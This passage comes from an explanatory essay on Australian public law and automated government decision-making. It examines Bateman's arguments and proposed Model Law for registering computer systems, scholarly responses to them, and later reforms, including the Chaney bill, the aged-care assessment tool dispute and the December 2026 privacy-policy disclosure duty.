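On the requirement of a human mental process, Bateman uses existing doctrine as the standard that a system must meet. Huggins prefers Kerr's dissent, as do Ng and colleagues, and thinks courts should adapt some doctrines within limits set by legal stability and coherence. Strictly requiring a human mental process supports scepticism about handing statutory powers to machines, but it may also deprive people of review once an agency has done so. Kerr's approach lets courts review more automated conduct without assuming that the conduct is lawful. For example, a court could accept that a program's refusal is a decision and then set it aside because the program fettered a discretion.

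Huggins also identifies bias as a problem, which Bateman's three premises do not directly address. The legal rule against bias is breached if the decision-maker had a closed mind, or if a fair-minded observer might think so, but a program has no mind. The people who chose its data may be too remote from the decision for their prejudices to count, and an official who trusts the output too readily can say that it was only one factor. Huggins sees more promise in arguing that a decision was unreasonable. In *Austral Fisheries* (1993), a court struck down a rule that rested on a "statistical fallacy", and decisions based on flawed code or data might fail for the same reason. However, unreasonableness is hard to establish, and a win in one case does not force the agency to fix the system for everyone else.

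### Reasons, transparency and the case for automation

Lyria Bennett Moses and Edward Santow focus on reasons in their 2020 article, *Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence: A Right to Reasons*. Huggins cites it when discussing whether an explanation of how an algorithm works satisfies a duty to give reasons. Ng and colleagues say that existing duties are based on the assumption that a human made the whole decision, and that it is unclear what they require for automated decisions.

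Ng and colleagues also look beyond letters of explanation to individuals. Freedom of information law could in principle reveal how an agency bought, trained and tested a system, but it gives access only to documents, which the agency may not have created or kept. It also protects trade secrets, and in *Cordover* (2015) the tribunal relied on that protection to uphold the electoral commission's refusal to release the source code of its vote-counting software. Ng and colleagues think public law should be able to correct faults in a whole system as well as protect the individuals who challenge it. Bateman's 2020 premises concern whether a particular exercise of power is lawful, so their views differ from his more in emphasis than in substance.

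Perry is more hopeful about automation than Bateman. In work with Alexander Smith that Ng and colleagues quote, Perry says that automated systems can process large amounts of data "more quickly, more reliably and less expensively" than people, and sees a useful role for them where government makes frequent decisions. On this view, automation with legal authority and proper safeguards can be lawful and more consistent than a large staff of officials. But Perry warns that using a pre-programmed system for a discretionary decision, without human oversight, could amount to a failure to exercise the discretion. Their legal concerns are therefore similar, and they differ mainly in that Bateman starts from doubt while Perry gives more weight to the benefits.

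The NSW Ombudsman, who handles complaints about state agencies, took a similarly conditional approach in a 2021 report, *The New Machinery of Government*. Its tests for lawful automation cover proper authorisation, appropriate procedures, appropriate assessment of the case and adequate documentation. Deeming provisions mainly help with authorisation. Bateman commented on drafts of the report, but that does not mean the Ombudsman endorsed his 2020 argument.

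In 2026, Gordon offered a similar checklist of lawful authority, procedural fairness, transparency, intelligible reasons and reviewability. Both lists allow automation that meets their standards.

Huggins's review of a 2025 book by Ng raises the possibility that courts will hold automated systems valid as the technology becomes more reliable. Reliability would help where the complaint is that a program misapplied the Act or miscalculated a payment. But a more reliable program would still lack the mental process that the *Pintarich* majority required, so a court would still need a deeming provision or a different test.

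### How scholars have used Bateman's article

Much of the agreement with Bateman comes from scholars who reached similar conclusions by their own reasoning. Huggins cites Bateman's 2020 article in footnotes but never discusses it at length. One footnote lists it among five works that describe a tension between automation and administrative law. Others cite it on particular points, including whether anyone gives a case an "active intellectual process" when a system does the work, and what deeming provisions mean after *Pintarich*. In the fullest footnote, Huggins reports Bateman's argument that reasons must come from the person who exercised the power, "rather than a lawyer or public relations expert", which casts doubt on whether an automated system can produce legally compelling reasons.

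In their main text, Jobberns and Guihot rely on one part of Bateman's reasoning, his view that deeming provisions take priority over conflicting doctrine. They use it to argue that Parliament should have debated those provisions more carefully. Neither they nor Huggins tests the three premises or directly criticises the argument.

The clearest opposing views in Huggins's survey come from abroad. The American scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in 2017 that agencies' use of machine learning "can comfortably fit" within conventional legal limits. Marion Oswald argued in 2018 that English rules on reasons, relevant considerations and fettering could apply to decisions made with algorithms. Both works predate Bateman's article and concern other legal systems, so neither is a reply to it.

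## What law did Bateman propose, and how does it compare with later reforms?

Bateman's Model Law would require an agency to register a computer system before using it to exercise public power. Decisions made by an unregistered system would have no legal effect. The Model Law is a ten-page template that governments could adapt, and Australia has not enacted it. In a companion paper, *Explanatory Memorandum* (2021), Bateman cites the registration systems of Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York City and proposes something similar for national governments.

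### Who registers, and what goes in an entry

Bateman places the duty on every "agency", a term broad enough to include a single official, a tribunal or a court. The duty also applies to private organisations that exercise public authority, such as contractors. It covers any computerised system that makes decisions or "materially impacts" decision-making, whatever the technology, so it would cover Robodebt's simple arithmetic as well as a machine-learning model.

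A system needs an entry only if the agency exercises public authority through it, which means using a legal power or performing a legal obligation for a public purpose. Bateman illustrates this with two gates, which could be almost identical machines. Software that opens the boom gate at an agency's car park needs no entry, because it exercises no power under legislation for a public purpose. Software that opens a passenger gate at the border and grants the passenger a visa at the same time does need one, because granting a visa exercises a power under immigration law.

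The definition also covers obligations under the general law, which judges make. A program that pays an agency's suppliers performs a contractual obligation, arguably for a public purpose, so the agency might have to register its accounting software.

Each entry covers one system and sets out five matters:

1. the legal authority that the agency wants to exercise through the system;
2. the name and official title of the person responsible for supervising it;
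3. its technical specifications;
4. a simplified description of those specifications;
5. a statement of its impact on legal rights and responsibilities.

The technical specifications include the system's objectives and data, the criteria for evaluating its performance and the processes for monitoring it. Agencies would not have to disclose trade secrets. Bateman compares the level of detail to that in public registers of patents and therapeutic goods.

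Requiring an agency to name its legal authority responds to the 2020 concern about lawfulness, because someone has to look for the power before the agency turns the system on. For Robodebt, officials would have had to identify a law that let them demand money based on an annual average, and no such law existed. They might still have cited the general power to recover debts and gone ahead, since the Model Law does not let the registration authority reject an entry. But welfare lawyers could have compared the cited power with the published method from the start.

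Naming a supervisor only partly addresses the concern about human responsibility. The supervisor must be a natural person who is legally responsible for monitoring the system rather than making the decisions, and could watch the error rate across a million cases without considering any one of them. By contrast, the nominee under the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's drafting guidance is usually the minister or someone senior in the agency, who may know little about the software. An agency could name both people, but then the one who answers for a decision would not understand how the program reached it.

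The register would be less useful for obtaining reasons for a decision. If the department had registered the model that scored Mara's waiver application, the entry would have shown that the model learned from past decisions. Her lawyer could have used that to argue that the department had fettered its discretion, but the entry would not have explained why Mara scored 0.31.

### Publication and the security exemption

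Anyone would have a legally enforceable right to search the register online or at a public computer terminal. Agencies could not redact their entries.

The exemption concerns the armed forces, national security and public security, including law enforcement. Agencies would still have to register systems in these areas, but the registration authority could withhold the supervisor's name, the technical specifications and the simplified description if it determined in writing that publishing the entry would cause "serious harm to the national interest". The legal authority, the statement about rights and the determination itself would stay public. Courts and investigators could still obtain the withheld details under other laws. The memorandum describes the exemption more loosely, as if the whole entry would be withheld.

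The registration authority can keep information secret, so its independence matters. Bateman would free it from political direction and allow its officers to be dismissed only for proven misbehaviour, incapacity or legal wrongdoing.

### What happens if an agency doesn't register

Under Article 5, an attempt to exercise legal authority through an unregistered system is "of no legal force or effect". Registration does not cure any other illegality, so an agency that registered a program and then used it to fetter a discretion would still act unlawfully. Registration is in this respect weaker than a deeming provision, which can supply authority that a program would otherwise lack.

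Invalidity would help people who want to resist a decision. If the welfare agency had not registered its debt-collection system, a recipient could have defeated the demand on that ground, without proving that averaging was wrong. Someone whose application the system refused would gain less, because the application would go back to being undecided.

The rule could hurt people who had received a favourable decision. A traveller who passed through an unregistered border gate would have no valid visa and probably no idea of the problem. If an unregistered program had approved someone's pension, the government might demand the money back. Joseph Pintarich borrowed money in reliance on a letter that the tax office later disowned. Article 5 could put thousands of people in a similar position, because a single missing entry would invalidate every decision the system had made. The Model Law does not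 protect them, but a parliament that adopted it could fix this fairly easily, for example by letting only the affected person argue that a decision is invalid, or by keeping favourable decisions in force until an official had reconsidered them.

Agencies may amend their entries, but Bateman also does not specify whether a system with an outdated or incomplete entry counts as unregistered. Suppose an agency retrains a model every month and forgets to update the description of its data. If the lapse invalidates the model's decisions, a clerical slip could have enormous consequences, but if it doesn't, agencies have little reason to keep their entries accurate.

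### Tools that advise an official

The Model Law may also fail to cover many of the systems it seems designed to cover. Its definition of a system includes software that merely "materially impacts" a decision, which suggests that advisory tools count. But the duty to register applies to the "use" of a system, and Bateman defines use as operation "without the direct intervention of a natural person". If an official reads a program's recommendation and signs the decision, a person has arguably intervened, and the agency may not have to register the program.

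A court could avoid that result by focusing on how the software itself operates. COMPAS, for instance, calculates a score without human intervention, even though a judge then decides the sentence. This reading gives more effect to the words "materially impacts". However, those words would still have some effect on the narrower reading, because they would cover a program that feeds its results into another program. A court might also hesitate to read the duty broadly when the penalty for breaching it is invalidity.

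Under the narrower reading, agencies could easily keep such a system off the register. A signature from one of Nevada's benefit referees might be enough, however little time the referee spent on the case. Yet the public most needs to know about the software in these cases, because the signed decision looks like an official's own work. Bateman could have closed the gap by defining "use" to include any operation of a system that contributes to a decision.

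### The consultations

Bateman tested drafts in 15 consultation sessions between January and April 2020, according to the memorandum. He consulted the federal and New South Wales ombudsmen, the tax office, three large consulting firms and several research bodies, among others. Most spoke on condition of anonymity, so readers cannot tell from the published comments which organisations supported the proposal.

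The first draft defined technical specifications in terms of software, hardware and data. Participants thought this was too broad to be helpful, so Bateman added objectives, performance standards and monitoring. Participants also disagreed about whether a central body or each agency should run the register. Bateman compromised by having agencies write the entries and a single authority maintain them.

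Some asked why the proposed law should cover only computers, since officials can also process people mechanically by writing scores on paper and passing them along. Bateman kept the limit because the law is meant to address the imbalance in cognitive capacity that arises when officials use advanced technology, so a clerk who divides a year's income by 26 on paper would not have to register anything.

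Bateman rejected three more serious objections:

- **Fraud detection.** Several participants warned that systems for catching fraud stop working once people know about them. Bateman replied that agencies need not publish source code or give away "the secret" of a system, and that disclosing its core functions and data matters more than complete secrecy. This is persuasive for many systems, but sometimes the choice of data is itself the secret. The security exemption might cover some fraud investigations as law enforcement, though an agency would struggle to show that publishing details of a welfare-fraud program would seriously harm the national interest.
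- **Expertise.** All the participants discussed whether agencies had the technical capacity to comply. Many agencies lacked staff who could assess legal and policy risks from a technical perspective. Bateman made no change, because the law is meant to push agencies into building that capacity. An agency that cannot describe its own system probably should not be using it to decide people's rights, but a government would still need to allow time and money for the work, and the Model Law contains no transition period for existing systems.
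- **Harshness.** Some participants wanted liability only where an unregistered system caused harm, or no legal penalty at all. Bateman agreed that invalidity is "harsh" and "absolute" and kept it as a deliberate incentive. The reply considers the burden on agencies and their contractors, but not the burden on people who had relied on a favourable decision.

### Federal reform since 2023

In 2023, the Robodebt Royal Commission called for "a consistent legal framework" for automation in government services, a phrase the independent federal MP Kate Chaney quoted in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026). The commission also recommended a body to monitor automated decisions. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, Chaney told Parliament that the government had accepted both recommendations but implemented neither.

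In 2024 the government assigned the Attorney-General's Department to develop a framework, according to the background to one submission, *Automated Decision-Making*. The department's public consultation closed in January 2025. In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework to "better regulate" automated decisions in federal agencies, techpartner.news reported in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026).

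Meanwhile, automation had caused a new dispute in aged care. A human assessor examines an older person and enters the results into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which determines the person's level of support. Assessors could not override the result, even when they thought it clinically inappropriate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). In January 2027, the government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances.

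Similar concerns have arisen about the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disability. In *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026), Chaney describes a process in which even the appeals tribunal could only order a new assessment and have the department run the tool again. In June, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) objected that the government's NDIS bill removed many of the protections that normally apply to human decisions.

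The Model Law would not have solved the aged-care problem. The department would have had to publish how the tool worked and who supervised it, which might have exposed the lack of an override earlier. But once the department had registered the tool, the Model Law would not have required the department to let assessors correct results.

### The Chaney bill

Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026. The parliamentary tracking site OPAX lists it as still before Parliament, with no votes or later stages (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). Its prospects look poor without government support. OPAX lists five earlier bills from Chaney, of which none has passed and four have dropped off the parliamentary agenda.

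OPAX's machine-written summary of the bill carries a warning about possible errors, but its main points match MP Kate Chaney's own account. Federal bodies would have to assess the risks before automating significant administrative action, tell people when automation had affected them and give a meaningful explanation. The bill would also create a public register and allow the Commonwealth Ombudsman to review and audit systems. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), Chaney also promises human oversight and override for high-risk decisions and a fast right to review.

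According to OPAX's summary, the bill would prohibit automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. This goes further than the Model Law, which relies on the existing rule against fettering to protect discretion. Under the bill, the department probably could not have used a program to refuse Mara's waiver unless an exception applied. The prohibition might have less effect in aged care. If the law makes a person's funding depend on the tool's calculation, the department can argue that there is no discretion left to protect. The override would then matter more, because it would let an official depart from the calculation.

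Chaney's policy paper also calls for more technical disclosure than Bateman does. It proposes publishing "system weights", the numbers that determine how much each factor counts, and the results of pre-launch tests. Chaney would allow a few exceptions for commercial secrets and for systems that people could game. Technical disclosure was one of the less popular ideas in a survey of Chaney's electorate. Nearly 65% of the 761 respondents supported it, while nearly 85% supported telling people when a decision about them is automated.

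Chaney relies mainly on a well-resourced independent body, such as the Ombudsman, for enforcement, while Bateman relies on invalidity. An Ombudsman can investigate a whole system without waiting for someone to sue. Invalidity is the stronger threat to an agency, but someone has to discover the missing entry and raise it.

Although both proposals include a public register, there is no evidence that Bateman influenced the bill. Chaney attributes it to the Royal Commission's recommendations and to consultation with legal experts, advocates and constituents. Registers were also a familiar idea by then, as Bateman's examples from other cities show.

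### The privacy-policy duty

A narrower reform is already law. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* sets out three conditions, all of which must apply:

1. The organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it.
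2. The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests.
3. The program uses personal information about that person.

The policy must then state the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds of decisions they contribute to.

This duty applies to many advisory tools that the Model Law might not cover. A program that ranks applicants can be covered even if a manager makes the final choice, depending on how much the manager relies on the ranking and can override it. The privacy regulator's guidance, released on 30 September with the OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026), also covers simple technology. HopgoodGanim Lawyers explain that even a spreadsheet with automated formulas can count.

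That breadth also distinguishes the duty from the federal policy on responsible AI use, which would not have covered Robodebt. Chaney points out that the policy requires only an internal register and does not apply to the non-AI tools that make up most government automation.

| | Model Law | Chaney bill | Privacy duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Public bodies and private bodies exercising public authority | Federal government bodies | Agencies and businesses under the Privacy Act |
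| Public register | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit on automating discretion | None beyond existing law | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| Human override | No | For high-risk uses | No |
| Explanation to the person affected | No | Yes | No |

In other ways, the privacy duty requires much less of an agency than Bateman's Model Law would. A privacy policy describes kinds of decisions, so a reader may not be able to identify a particular system. The agency does not have to name its legal authority or a responsible official. The duty also applies only when personal information is involved, so it would probably not cover the program that compared "Cairnscrete Pumping" with "Cairns Concrete Pumping", which the Model Law would cover.
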